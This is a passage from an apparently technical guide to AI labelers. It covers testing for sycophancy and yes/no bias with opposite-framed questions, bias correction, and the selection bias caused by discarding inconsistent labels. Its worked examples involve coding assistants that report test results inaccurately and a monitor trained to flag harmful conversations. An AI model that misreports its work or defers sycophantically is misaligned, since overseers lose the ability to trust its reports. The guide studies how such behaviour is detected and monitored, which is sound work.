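Read this way, Braun's counts show four models leaning toward yes and one with almost no lean. Some of the extra yes answers may come from models that misread "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" and answered yes to mean that the clause was valid. Either way, the data don't establish a general preference for "no", but they show that the choice of baseline can easily reverse a conclusion about a model's habits.

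Braun also asked "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?", which is more leading than "Do you agree?" All five models said yes to it more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Braun warns that a yes to such a question can be ambiguous, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. But the questions had correct answers, which makes the test closer to a labeling task than most research on leading questions. In German and Polish, the wording also changed the answers significantly but in no consistent direction, so a template also needs testing in the language it will use.

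### Newer models resist "right?"

Adding "right?" to a statement pushes many recent models away from agreeing with it, whereas the opposite-framing check assumes that a leading question pulls the labeler toward its premise. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh tested 106 models on 20 everyday choices with no correct answer. Half were matters of taste, such as what to name a puppy, and half were larger decisions, such as whether to rent or buy a home. Each model received a neutral question ("Is Cooper the better choice?"), a confident tag ("Cooper is the better choice, right?") and a tentative one ("Cooper is the better choice, maybe?"). Parikh asked about both options in each choice so that a preference for one option would cancel out.

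On average, the models said yes to 48 percent of the neutral questions, 41 percent of those ending in "right?" and 68 percent of those ending in "maybe?" Compared with the neutral question, "right?" significantly reduced agreement in 35 models and increased it in eight. In five of the six model families that Parikh followed over time, "right?" increased agreement in older releases and reduced it in newer ones. It raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo but lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol, and raised it by 7 in Claude 3 Haiku but lowered it by 39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. The increases in the oldest models were mostly too small to be statistically significant, and DeepSeek's models never became resistant.

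The size of the effect also depends on the neutral question. When the neutral question named both options, models said yes 31 percent of the time, and adding "right?" lowered agreement by 1 point on average. When it was "Should I go with Cooper?", they said yes 71 percent of the time, and adding "right?" lowered agreement by 17 points. An engineer who reports that a labeler resists leading questions therefore has to say which neutral question was the baseline. Comparing two leads that differ by one word, such as "right?" and "maybe?", avoids this problem.

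Parikh concludes that the resistant models are responding to the grammatical form of the request rather than discounting the user's opinion, because the same preference in another form has the opposite effect. "I've settled on Cooper. Is it the better choice?" raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the tag "right?" lowered agreement by 28 points, while the stated preference raised it by 48. Replacing "right?" with "correct?" had nearly the same effect as the original tag, with a correlation of 0.89 across models.

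Training against sycophancy might explain this if the training examples often used tag questions, but Parikh could not test this directly. The study also covered checkpoints from successive training stages of four open models, and none resisted the tag. When Parikh had models answer with letters instead of "yes" and "no", 48 of the 49 models with a clear negative effect still had one, so the resistance is more than a bias toward the word "no". The older models' agreement mostly shrank with letters, so part of it was probably a habit of saying "yes".

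When a labeler tends to say no to questions ending in "right?", its no is weak evidence of judgment. Suppose it answers no to "This reply reports its test results inaccurately, right?" It may have read the log, or it may just be following its habit. A yes to the opposite question is better evidence because the labeler gave it despite that habit. A consistent pair from such a labeler still has some value, but the no is weaker evidence than it seems.

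The choice of lead also determines how many guesses the check catches. The next table uses GPT-5.6 Luna's average rates of answering yes in Parikh's experiment. The last column gives the chance of getting one yes and one no if the model were guessing about an item and answered yes at that rate each time.

| Form of the question | Share of yes answers | Chance of passing by luck |
|---|---|---|
| "Is Cooper the better choice?" | 48% | 50% |
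| "Cooper is the better choice, right?" | 20% | 32% |
| "Cooper is the better choice, maybe?" | 66% | 45% |
| "I've settled on Cooper. Is it the better choice?" | 96% | 8% |

The calculation simplifies by treating every item as equally undecided, but it suggests that stating a belief would catch far more of Luna's guesses than adding "right?" For the coding assistant, the pair could be "I think this test report is accurate. Is it accurate?" and "I think this test report is inaccurate. Is it inaccurate?" The stronger lead would also discard more correct labels that the labeler is less sure of, so the engineer should test it before adopting it.

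Parikh required a yes or no, which is a limitation especially for labeling, because a "no" could mean either disagreement or a refusal to choose. A person read 47 longer replies that began with "no" and found that 24 were refusals or versions of "it depends". A labeler that can answer "can't tell" is less likely to answer "no" when it is uncertain.

### Separating position, word and verdict

A labeler that says yes to both questions in a pair may favor the word "yes", the option printed first, or agreeing with whatever the question proposes. Reversing the question shows that something is wrong but not which habit caused it. Huang separated these habits with 1.35 million trials on ten models in 23 configurations, which differed mainly in how much the model could reason before answering. The trials used 20 moral dilemmas, with the approve/oppose pairs described earlier.

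The first step is to measure the pull, as defined in the section on scoring, with "yes" printed before "no", and then again with "no" printed first. Call the results d₁ and d₂. A preference for the first option favors "yes" in d₁ and "no" in d₂, while a preference for a word has the same effect on both. Therefore

position effect = (d₁ − d₂)/2

word effect = (d₁ + d₂)/2

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a pull of −0.91 with "yes" first, and Huang's results imply −0.49 with "no" first. Half the difference, −0.21, is the bias toward the last option reported earlier, and the average, −0.70, is the reported bias toward the word "no". An engineer who tested only with "yes" first would have attributed the whole −0.91 to the bias toward the word "no".

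The word effect still combines two habits, favoring the word "yes" and favoring an affirmative verdict. Huang separated them by having models answer with letters. In one version of the instruction, A meant yes and B meant no, and another version swapped the meanings. Two questions, two letter assignments and two printed orders make eight combinations. A model that always picks A gives the affirmative answer in half of them, as does a model that always picks the first option. If a model gives the affirmative answer more than half the time across all eight, a preference for a letter or a position can't explain the excess.

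GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning turned off, passes the simpler test. Its pull on ordinary yes/no questions was −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. When it answered with letters, its pull toward the affirmative verdict was +0.42, so it affirmed what the question proposed about 71 percent of the time. The pull stayed positive with four other pairs of answer labels, including "1" and "2", and at all three reasoning levels. One possible explanation is that a bias against the word "yes" offsets Luna's bias toward affirming when it answers in words.

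When Huang reworded the whole question instead of changing only the verb, the verdict effect fell to between +0.07 and +0.13 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. A bias of −0.29 toward the word "no" also appeared in the yes/no version.

The hidden preference may do little harm in a pipeline that uses the yes/no version. But if an engineer tests Luna with yes/no answers and then labels the dataset with letter answers, Luna could affirm both premises on many of the items it is unsure about.

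Reasoning reduces some of these habits. Sonnet 4.5's pull with "yes" first moved 0.70 closer to zero when it could reason at length, and Luna's verdict effect fell from 0.42 to 0.22 at high effort. But a model asked to reason a little may not reason at all. At the low setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning on 96.5 percent of calls, and Claude Sonnet 5 used none on 99.1 percent. The engineer should therefore record how much reasoning the labeler did during the test.

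Similar scores may mean different things because easy items can hide the effect of wording. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash both had overall pulls near zero. GPT-5.4 mini was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis, so the wording could easily have swayed its answers. Gemini was close to undecided on only three, and in Huang's statistical model, its small overall pull came from two larger effects that canceled out.

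Even after measuring the labeler's habits, the engineer still has to ask both questions about each item. Huang used the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 to predict its pull on ten new dilemmas. The predicted average was −0.44 and the observed average was −0.49, but the correlation between prediction and result on individual dilemmas was only 0.20. A test like this can estimate how often wording will affect the labels, but it can't reliably identify which labels will be affected.

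Parikh's choices and Huang's dilemmas have no agreed correct answers, and each experiment used only 20 items. A labeler has much less room to follow the question's wording when a log plainly shows a failed test than when the question is about a puppy's name. In a labeling pipeline, the effects will probably be smaller on clear cases, but may be just as large where the log is ambiguous. Hwang and colleagues' tasks are more like labeling, but the newest judge they tested was GPT-5, and they didn't use leading premises.

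### Correcting the lean instead of filtering

If the labeler favors one answer, an engineer might subtract the bias and keep every label. Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, measured bias as the number of yes answers minus the number of no answers, divided by the number of questions. The correct answer was yes for half of their questions, such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?", and no for the other half, such as the same question about a trolley, so an unbiased model would score about zero.

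The study covered 16 open models from four families. Without examples in the prompt, all four families leaned toward yes on questions about the properties of things, and three leaned toward no on questions about briefly described situations. Adding an instruction and two examples reversed the lean in some cases, which again shows that a model has no single yes-bias that an engineer could look up.

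Bhatt and Ivanova tried two corrections. For the first, they measured how probable "yes" and "no" were when the model was given no question, and subtracted that preference. The results were erratic, and in one setting the correction replaced the original bias with a slightly larger one in the opposite direction. For the second, they used the model's average preference on other questions from the same dataset. This removed nearly all the bias and raised average accuracy slightly.

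Their later paper, *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026), applies the second idea to 12 open models and ten datasets. The labeler assigns a log probability to each possible answer. The engineer averages these values over a set of questions in which each answer is correct equally often, then subtracts each answer's average from its value on every new item. If "yes" averages −0.4 and "no" averages −1.6, an item with −0.6 for "yes" and −0.8 for "no" gets corrected values of −0.2 and +0.8. The label changes from yes to no because "yes" leads "no" by only 0.2 on this item, compared with 1.2 on average.

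About 100 questions were enough for a stable correction. The largest gain was for the Llama 3.1 8B base model, whose accuracy on simple reading-comprehension questions rose from 59 to 88 percent. Most of the instruction-tuned models, which were less biased to begin with, improved much less.

The corrections rarely transferred, though. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80 percent of both the bias reduction and the accuracy gain. 22 percent of transfers to another dataset succeeded, but only 10 percent of transfers to another model or another prompt format did. An engineer who changes the prompt format has to measure the correction again.

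Correcting the labeler's bias toward yes or no is a serious alternative to the opposite-framing check because it needs only one call per item and discards nothing. However, it requires access to the model's probabilities, which not every provider offers, and it doesn't identify the items on which the labeler is guessing. Correcting first can also weaken the check, which catches guesses because the bias pulls both answers toward the same word. If the engineer removes that bias, guesses are more likely to produce one yes and one no, and more of them will pass.

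### A test protocol

The test should use the labeler exactly as the pipeline will, with the same model version, system prompt, reasoning setting and answer format. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, a model agreed with the user's stance 93 percent of the time when the prompt cast it as a casual friend. The rate was 2 percent when the prompt cast it as an expert and 5 percent with no persona, so a test without a persona would have missed the problem.

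Testing a closely related model is also a poor substitute for testing the labeler itself. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) measured how much 30 open models gave way to pressure on 240 moral questions, using 741 checkpoints from across their training. Models with the same pretrained base but different later training often gave way on different questions, even when their averages were similar. In predicting where one version of Tülu 3 would give way, using its own checkpoint from preference training removed 85 percent of the remaining error, while using a sibling model removed 19 percent.

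For the coding assistant, a reasonable test set is 200 replies with known answers, 100 with accurate test reports and 100 with inaccurate ones. If inaccurate reports are rare, a random sample might contain only ten, which is too few to reveal the labeler's tendency to miss them. The engineer can establish the answers by rerunning the tests and create matched items by changing a correct result in a reply to an incorrect one. Invented mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones, so the set should also include real misreports and many ambiguous logs.

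The labeler then answers every combination of the following versions:

- the premise that the report is accurate, and the premise that it is inaccurate
- a neutral question, and a leading one
- "yes" printed first, and "no" printed first
- answers in words, answers with A for yes and B for no, and answers with those letters swapped

The test takes 24 calls per reply, plus one that repeats a version unchanged to measure chance variation. Testing 200 replies therefore takes 5,000 calls. Labeling 100,000 replies with two questions each takes 200,000 calls, so the test adds 2.5 percent to the cost. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses a similar design for conversations in which the user pushes back. Its control conversation omits only the line that applies pressure.

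If the labels are preferences between two responses, the engineer should also swap the responses. The next table lists the patterns to look for.

| Pattern in the answers | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Yes to both leading questions, but consistent on the neutral pair | Sycophancy toward the asker |
| No to both leading questions, but consistent on the neutral pair | Resistance to that form of question |
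| The same answer to both questions, with or without a lead | A general lean toward yes or no, or a badly matched pair |
| Answers change when the printed order changes | Preference for a position |
| A lean that appears with "yes" and "no" but disappears with letters | Preference for a word |
| A preference for A, whichever answer it stands for | Preference for a letter |
| A preference for whichever letter means yes | Preference for the affirmative verdict |
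| As many changes between identical calls as between opposite leads | Chance variation |
| Consistent but wrong answers in every version | Firm errors |

If the labeler accepts both premises for 10 percent of 200 replies, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 14 percent. That is precise enough to detect a serious fault but not to rank two similar labelers.

The engineer should test at least two kinds of leading wording, since a labeler unaffected by one may change its answers in response to another. The invented results below are for one labeler on the same 200 replies.

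| Pair of questions | Consistent | Correct among those | Double acceptances | Double rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 168 | 142 (85%) | 18 | 14 |
| Ending in "right?" | 150 | 130 (87%) | 5 | 45 |
| Beginning with "I think" | 136 | 124 (91%) | 60 | 4 |

The "I think" pair shows that this labeler often defers to a plainly stated belief. The "right?" pair alone would miss this sycophancy, because the labeler hardly ever accepts both premises when asked that way. Switching from "right?" to "I think" removes eight more wrong labels but also six more correct ones, which is probably worth it if the engineer has plenty of data. A difference that small could be due to chance, so the engineer should confirm it on fresh replies.

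If a preference for a word, letter or position causes most of the contradictions, changing the answer format may help more than filtering. Huang had models state their decisions in their own words and used a second model to convert each statement into a label. Two of these converting models, from different companies, agreed on 99.3 percent of the statements and never assigned opposite decisions to the same statement. This format removes the printed options, but a labeler answering in its own words could still defer to a leading premise.

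The test needs repeating whenever the template or model changes, and occasionally even when neither does. When Huang sent identical prompts to GPT-5.6 Luna again three to 14 days later, only 85.6 percent of the answers were the same, compared with 97.5 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 after four weeks. Much of Luna's variation was probably due to chance. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 began refusing two of the dilemmas between rounds of testing, although its model name had not changed. Keeping a few dozen of the known replies and relabeling them with each new batch would reveal such a change early.

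## Handling the labels that fail, and the selection bias from discarding them

An item fails the opposite-framing check when its two answers contradict each other. The simplest solution is to delete the items that fail, but they are rarely a random sample, so deleting them changes the mix of items that remain. Statisticians call this selection bias, and it can occur even if every remaining label is right.

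### What discarding does to a dataset

Suppose a company wants to train a monitor to detect harmful conversations. An AI labeler judges 1,000 transcripts, of which 100 are harmful. Users who want harmful help often disguise their requests, so harmful transcripts are harder to judge. Only half of them pass the check, compared with 90 percent of the harmless ones. The filter keeps 50 harmful and 810 harmless transcripts, and the harmful share falls from 10 to 5.8 percent. For simplicity, assume the labeler is right about every transcript that passes.

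If π is the harmful share before filtering, and a and b are the pass rates of harmful and harmless transcripts, the share afterwards is

πa / [πa + (1 − π)b]

When a and b are equal, the share stays at π no matter how many transcripts the filter removes. A check that rejected half of each class would remove 500 of the company's transcripts without changing the proportions. This check removes only 140, but those include half of the harmful transcripts.

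The distortion also affects the probabilities a monitor learns. If passing depends only on the class, filtering multiplies the odds that any given kind of transcript is harmful by a/b, here 0.56. A monitor that learned the filtered proportions exactly would assign a 36 percent probability of harm to a transcript whose true probability is 50 percent, and would not flag it at an alarm threshold of 50 percent.

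### Weighting by pass rate

The engineer can restore the original proportions by weighting each remaining transcript by one divided by the pass rate of its class. Each harmful transcript that passed then also represents one that failed.

| Class | Transcripts | Pass rate | Kept | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 50% | 50 | 2.00 | 100 |
| Harmless | 900 | 90% | 810 | 1.11 | 900 |
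| Total | 1,000 | 86% | 860 | | 1,000 |

To calculate the weights, the engineer needs the pass rate of each class. The labeler's contradictory answers don't show which class a failed transcript belongs to, so people have to label at least a sample of the failures. Suppose they find that about 36 percent of the 140 failures are harmful. Then about 50 harmful transcripts failed and 50 passed, so the pass rate for harmful transcripts is about 50 out of 100. A test set with known answers can give a first estimate of the pass rates, but its items may be easier or harder than the real ones.

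Weighting restores the number of harmful transcripts but not necessarily the kinds. Suppose 60 of the 100 harmful transcripts contain open threats and the other 40 show a user being slowly manipulated. If 50 of the threats pass and none of the manipulation cases do, weighting counts each of those 50 twice. The dataset is 10 percent harmful again, but it contains no manipulation. A separate weight for manipulation can't fix this, because calculating it would mean dividing by a pass rate of zero.

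Weighting also works poorly when a kind of case hardly ever passes. If 4 of the 40 manipulation cases and 46 of the 60 threats had passed, each manipulation case would get a weight of 10 and each threat a weight of 1.3. A common formula for the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, gives about 21. The 50 harmful transcripts that passed would therefore estimate an average about as precisely as 21 equally weighted ones. One wrong label among the four manipulation cases would count as ten. Those four are also probably the most obvious cases, so they would poorly represent the 36 that failed.

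### What happens when researchers drop people

Survey researchers have long faced the same choice about whether to discard careless respondents' answers. *Methods to Identify Inattentive Respondents* (Berinsky, Margolis and Sances, 2015) describes screener questions, which tell people to give a particular answer. One asks for the respondent's favorite color after a paragraph telling them to select both red and green whatever they prefer. In several online surveys, about 60 to 70 percent of respondents passed, depending on the question.

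People who failed the attention checks gave worse data. They were less likely to notice when the researchers reversed an answer scale, so their political views looked less coherent. But women and older people were more likely to pass, and Black respondents were less likely to, so dropping everyone who failed would have changed whose opinions the survey measured. Berinsky and colleagues recommend publishing results for both attentive and inattentive respondents.

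Dropping people from an experiment is riskier if the check comes after the treatment. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but the treatment can affect who passes the check, so the people who remain may differ between groups. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, show that the resulting bias can go in either direction and be of any size. They found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that dropped people this way.

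Aronow and colleagues also repeated an experiment about attitudes to nuclear weapons. Participants read that a nuclear strike on a terrorist laboratory would be 90 percent effective, and that a conventional strike would be 90, 70 or 45 percent effective. The original researchers had dropped everyone who then gave the wrong answer about how the two options compared, and reported that support for a nuclear strike rose steadily as the conventional option got worse. In the repeat, which kept all of the roughly 2,700 participants, support was practically the same at 70 and 45 percent. Some people had seen the drop to 70 percent as large, although the researchers had meant it to be moderate. The check had removed these people for an interpretation that helped explain their support for a nuclear strike.

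Groups may no longer be comparable after the failures are discarded, even if they failed at similar rates. In the replication, 6.4 percent of people failed under one treatment and 7.5 percent under another, but women made up 24.9 percent of the first set of failures and 63.7 percent of the second.

The same thing can happen when an engineer uses filtered labels to compare two versions of a coding assistant. Suppose each version writes 1,000 test reports, 200 of them inaccurate. For the old version, 180 inaccurate and 720 accurate reports pass the check. For the new one, 120 inaccurate and 780 accurate reports pass. Both pass rates are 90 percent, but inaccurate reports make up 20 percent of those kept for the old version and 13 percent for the new one. The new version appears more honest only because its inaccurate reports are harder to judge.

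Aronow and colleagues consider it safe to exclude people who fail a check given before the treatment, because the treatment can't affect who fails. Similarly, an engineer can exclude items by rules fixed before labeling, such as removing replies that never mention tests. This also narrows the dataset, but the engineer can describe exactly how.

A check may also measure something other than attention. Varaine (2022), in *How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results*, gave people a fictional news story about either an economic decline or a boom, then asked which one the story had described. Their answers partly reflected what they already believed about the economy. Dropping those who failed mixed the effect of the story with that of these beliefs, and supported a hypothesis that was probably false. Similarly, a labeler that assumes coding agents usually tell the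 truth may pass the check on accurate reports without reading the logs, but contradict itself on inaccurate ones.

### Removing inconsistent raters

The closest human evidence comes from people who rate content for AI training. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that filtering out the most inconsistent raters flips the majority harm judgment on 18.6 percent of prompts. The data come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100.

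The paper's appendix gives a lower figure for this filter. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and took a majority vote on whether each of 150 prompts scored above 50. Removing the less consistent half of the raters changed the majority on 17 prompts, or 11.3 percent. Panels drawn only from the less consistent half differed from panels of all raters on 11 prompts. The two counts add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7 percent, so the headline figure apparently combines both comparisons.

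Even 11 percent is a large change, but some of it may be chance. Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts, with 64 percent at the middle three of 11 intended harm levels. A five-person vote on such prompts can easily go either way. Comparing panels drawn from random halves of the raters would show how many judgments change without any filter.

The direction of the change is harder to attribute to chance. The more consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so removing the less consistent ones raises the dataset's average harm rating. Unlike Berinsky and colleagues' respondents, the inconsistent raters had no clear demographic profile. Traits such as age, education and politics explained hardly any of the differences in consistency, so weighting the remaining raters by those traits would not undo the shift.

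It isn't clear that the stricter ratings are better. Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by dividing the variance of a person's ratings within one theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings. Under this measure, someone who distinguishes mild privacy requests from serious ones can appear less consistent than someone who gives every privacy prompt a similar score. An opposite-framed pair is a fairer test because both questions concern the same item. Still, the study shows that filtering for consistency can change the average judgment, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this improves reward models.

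### Gaps between groups

Selective classification is a similar filter, in which a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested it on five datasets of photos, X-rays and text in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. In each, the models had learned a misleading shortcut. For example, models trained to find fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays partly relied on chest tubes and other devices, because patients with fluid often have them. The models did badly on patients who had fluid but no such device, the patients most likely to need a diagnosis.

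When models answered only the cases they were more confident about, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the group with the lowest accuracy often improved little. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the models relied too much on negation words. When they answered half of the questions instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65 to 75 percent in the worst group and from 77 to 95 percent in the next-worst, widening the gap from 12 to 20 points. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photos that the models sorted by hair color, accuracy in the worst group fell as they answered fewer questions.

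Abstaining helps a group only if the model is less confident when it is wrong about that group. In the worst groups, the model made unusually many confident mistakes, so abstaining kept those mistakes and discarded less confident correct answers. Errors that persist under both framings have the same effect in the opposite-framing check, as in the earlier example of replies with misleading summary lines.

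Jones and colleagues found that abstaining improved accuracy in every group if they first trained the models to be about equally accurate across groups, though this requires knowing which group each training example belongs to. The equivalent in a labeling pipeline is to improve the labeler on the kind of item it labels least accurately before applying the filter, perhaps with clearer instructions or a fuller log.

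Later work has confirmed that the problem is general. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that models tend to be less certain about underrepresented groups, so even sending uncertain cases to people affects groups differently. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) adds that abstention falls unevenly on small subgroups, which fairness tests on broad categories can miss. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that a model answers the same share of cases from every group at every confidence threshold only if its confidence is statistically independent of the group. The shares can still be equal at one threshold by coincidence, and equal shares don't imply equal accuracy.

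All of these studies used confidence scores rather than contradictory answers. Huang found that wording has the strongest effect when a model is nearly undecided, so contradictions probably coincide with low confidence often enough to cause similar gaps. This still needs to be tested on opposite-framed pairs.

### The case for discarding

Despite these problems, discarding failed labels is sometimes the best choice, because they may contain hardly any information. In the earlier example with 1,000 coding replies, the discarded labels were no more accurate than chance.

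Hard items also get worse labels in practice. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B choose the better of two summaries and compared its choices with those of people who had also stated their confidence. The less confident the people were, the less often the model agreed with them. Labeling every item therefore produces the most errors on the hard ones.

A contradiction is reasonable when a question has no clear answer. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three expert raters judged the safety of AI responses about mental health. Their reliability, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, was below 0.40 on every criterion. For boundaries and ethical disclaimers it was 0.09, and averaging the three raters' scores raised it only to 0.22. If experts disagree this much, a confident label from any source would be arbitrary.

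People also give ratings when they have nothing to base them on. Ghafouri and colleagues describe someone who had to rate a chatbot's greeting in reply to "Hello" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 points. Deleting such items loses nothing, since further questioning won't produce a meaningful preference.

The main argument against discarding failed labels is that hard cases are often the reason for building the dataset. Li and colleagues warn that safety datasets already contain too many clear-cut cases and too few ambiguous ones, where systems are most likely to fail. Lin and colleagues argue that training a reward model only on easy pairs doesn't prepare it for difficult ones later. They kept the hard pairs but trained on them last.

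Discarding failed labels is therefore reasonable when the failures are few and evenly spread, or when people can't answer the question either. In the transcript example it would be a mistake, because the failures include half of the harmful conversations, and people could probably recognize most of those as harmful.

### Alternatives to discarding

Before choosing another treatment, the engineer should read a few dozen failures to see what went wrong. If most of them come from an ambiguous word or a missing answer option, the best solution is to correct the questions and relabel the items. Otherwise, there are four alternatives to discarding the failed labels.

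| Treatment | Extra cost per failed pair | When it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Discard it | The lost item | Failures are few and evenly spread, or the question has no clear answer |
| Average the answers into a soft label | None, or repeated calls to estimate probabilities | The averages match the share of correct answers in an audit |
| Ask again neutrally | One or two calls | The labeler is accurate on known items once the lead is gone |
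| Use a second model | Two calls, possibly to a more expensive model | The second model is right where the first one fails |
| Send it to a person | Several minutes of skilled work | The failures include important cases that people can judge |

A soft label is a graded one, like those Anthropic took from its labeler's probabilities. With only one call per question, however, a failed pair always averages 0.5. If all 140 failed transcripts got that label, they would count as 70 harmful ones. The harmful total would then be 120, or 12 percent of the dataset, which is too high, whereas discarding the failures makes the harmful share too low. If an audit shows that 36 percent of the failures are harmful, labeling each one 0.36 restores the correct total of 100, but an open threat and a harmless joke still get the same label.

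Averages are more useful when the engineer can see the labeler's probabilities, because they can then show which way it leans.

Another option is to give doubtful labels less weight in training. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, object that standard training treats a 3–2 vote between two responses the same as a 5–0 vote. Their method estimates how reliable each rater is and calculates a consistency score, s, which is 1 when the raters agree and 0 when their weighted votes are evenly split. With equally reliable raters, a 3–2 vote scores only 0.03. Each comparison then gets the weight

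½ [tanh(s/λ) + 1]

where λ controls how quickly the weight rises with agreement. The weight is never less than one half, so a closely split vote still has considerable influence. The method drops comparisons that it predicts to be ties, because this kind of training needs a preferred response. It also relies on several raters per item, and two contradictory answers from one labeler provide much less to work with.

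Asking the labeler a neutral question about the 140 failed transcripts takes little extra work, but it can bring back the unreliable labels that the filter removed. If the labeler has no stable view of these transcripts, its answers will be coin tosses. On average, it will correctly mark 25 of the harmful ones as harmful and wrongly mark 45 of the harmless ones as harmful. The dataset would then contain 120 transcripts labeled harmful, of which only 75 are. In the invented test results from the previous section, the neutral pair produced 32 more labels than the "I think" pair, but only 18 more correct ones.

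A second attempt is more promising if the labeler gets new evidence. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a procedure for checking factual answers in which the judge's verdict stands if the judge is confident. Otherwise, the judge searches the web and tries again, and an item that remains uncertain goes to a person. For the coding assistant, a program could rerun the tests and add the result to the log.

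Putting both questions to a second model would take 280 calls for the 140 failures, on top of the original 2,000. But it is hard to find a model that makes different mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three fast language models judged answers on which Jev had been most confidently wrong, and 96.0 percent of their verdicts repeated its error. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 50.3 percent. The opposite-framing check would probably miss such confident errors anyway, but sending Jev's uncertain verdicts to another judge didn't help much either. Even when the threshold was chosen in hindsight to maximize accuracy, the gain over the best single judge was at most 2.7 points. With more expensive models as the second judge, it was at most 1.7 points.

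A second model can still save money. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) describes a method that gives easy cases to weaker models and hard cases to stronger ones, while keeping a guaranteed rate of agreement with people. An engineer can check whether one model is stricter by having both label some of the items that passed. Without this check, the hard part of the dataset may follow a different standard from the rest.

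**Human review** is the most expensive option, but the check makes it more efficient by narrowing down what reviewers read. They would find 50 harmful transcripts among the 140 failures, compared with about 14 in a random sample of the same size from the full dataset.

If the company can review only 40 of the failures, it should choose them at random and give each a weight of 3.5, while the 860 transcripts that passed keep a weight of 1. On average, the 40 will include about 14 harmful transcripts, which the weighting scales up to represent the missing 50. If no manipulation cases passed the check, about 11 of the 14 will be manipulation cases, which weighting by pass rate couldn't restore.

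Human reviewers also make mistakes. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a method for sending the hardest comparisons to people. In two popular datasets of human preferences, the researchers reversed the 20 to 25 percent of labels that a reward model flagged as suspect, and training on the revised labels worked better. This suggests that the reversals corrected more labels than they made wrong.

Some human errors come from the way people approach the task. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that three language models with detailed definitions of harm were unanimous more often than three people. The people tended to choose only one category for a conversation even when several could apply, for example marking it as financial harm but not as non-violent crime. This result is a good reason to ask reviewers one clearly defined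 question at a time, although unanimity doesn't prove that the models were right.

### Records to keep

The engineer should keep every failed item with both answers, the exact questions and the model version, so that a better labeler can try the item again later. It also helps to record, for each topic, whether the labeler accepted or rejected both premises, so that opposite problems in different topics don't cancel out.

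Pass rates should be broken down by class, topic, difficulty and language, because an overall rate can hide large differences. The 86 percent in the transcript example could look like this:

| Language | Transcripts | Kept | Pass rate | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 800 | 720 | 90% | 80% | 83.7% |
| Polish | 200 | 140 | 70% | 20% | 16.3% |

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) recommends monitoring both each group's error rate and the share of its questions that the model answers. The method it describes limits each group's error rate partly by having the model answer fewer questions from groups with many errors.

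Difficulty has to be measured independently of the check, since calling an item hard because it failed would be circular. For comparisons between two responses, Lin and colleagues used the difference between their scores from a large reward model. A small difference indicated a hard choice and generally matched low confidence among human raters. For test reports, the length of the log or the number of failed commands might serve the same purpose.

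Estimating the pass rate for each class requires a gold audit, in which trusted people or a verifiable test label a random sample of the transcripts that failed. Suppose the company scales up to 100,000 transcripts with the same pass rates, so 14,000 fail, and 5,000 of those that pass are harmful. If an audit of 200 failures finds that 36 percent are harmful, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 29 to 42 percent. The pass rate for harmful transcripts is then between 46 and 55 percent, and their weight is between 1.8 and 2.2. That is precise enough to correct the class shares, but rare kinds of harm need their own, larger samples.

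Auditors should have a "no clear answer" option, which separates questions that nobody can settle from those that only the labeler found hard. They shouldn't see the labeler's answers or the leading questions, because either could influence their judgment.

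## Estimating how accurate the surviving labels are

The opposite-framing check passes or fails each label but doesn't estimate how likely the label is to be right. The accuracy of the labels that pass depends on how many firm errors the labeler makes, which can't be determined from its answers. In the earlier example with 1,000 coding replies, we could calculate that 81.6 percent of the kept labels were right only because the example fixed the number of firm errors in advance. With real data, the engineer has to check some of the kept labels to estimate their accuracy.

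### Auditing the labels that passed

The kept labels need a gold audit of their own, just as the failures do. Suppose it covers a random sample of 200 labels and finds 12 errors, or 6 percent. The Wilson interval shows how far the true error rate could plausibly be from that figure. For an observed error rate p in n labels, with z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

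which gives about 3.5 to 10.2 percent. In a dataset of 100,000 kept labels, that means between 3,500 and 10,200 wrong ones. An audit of 800 labels with the same error rate would narrow the range to between 4.6 and 7.9 percent.

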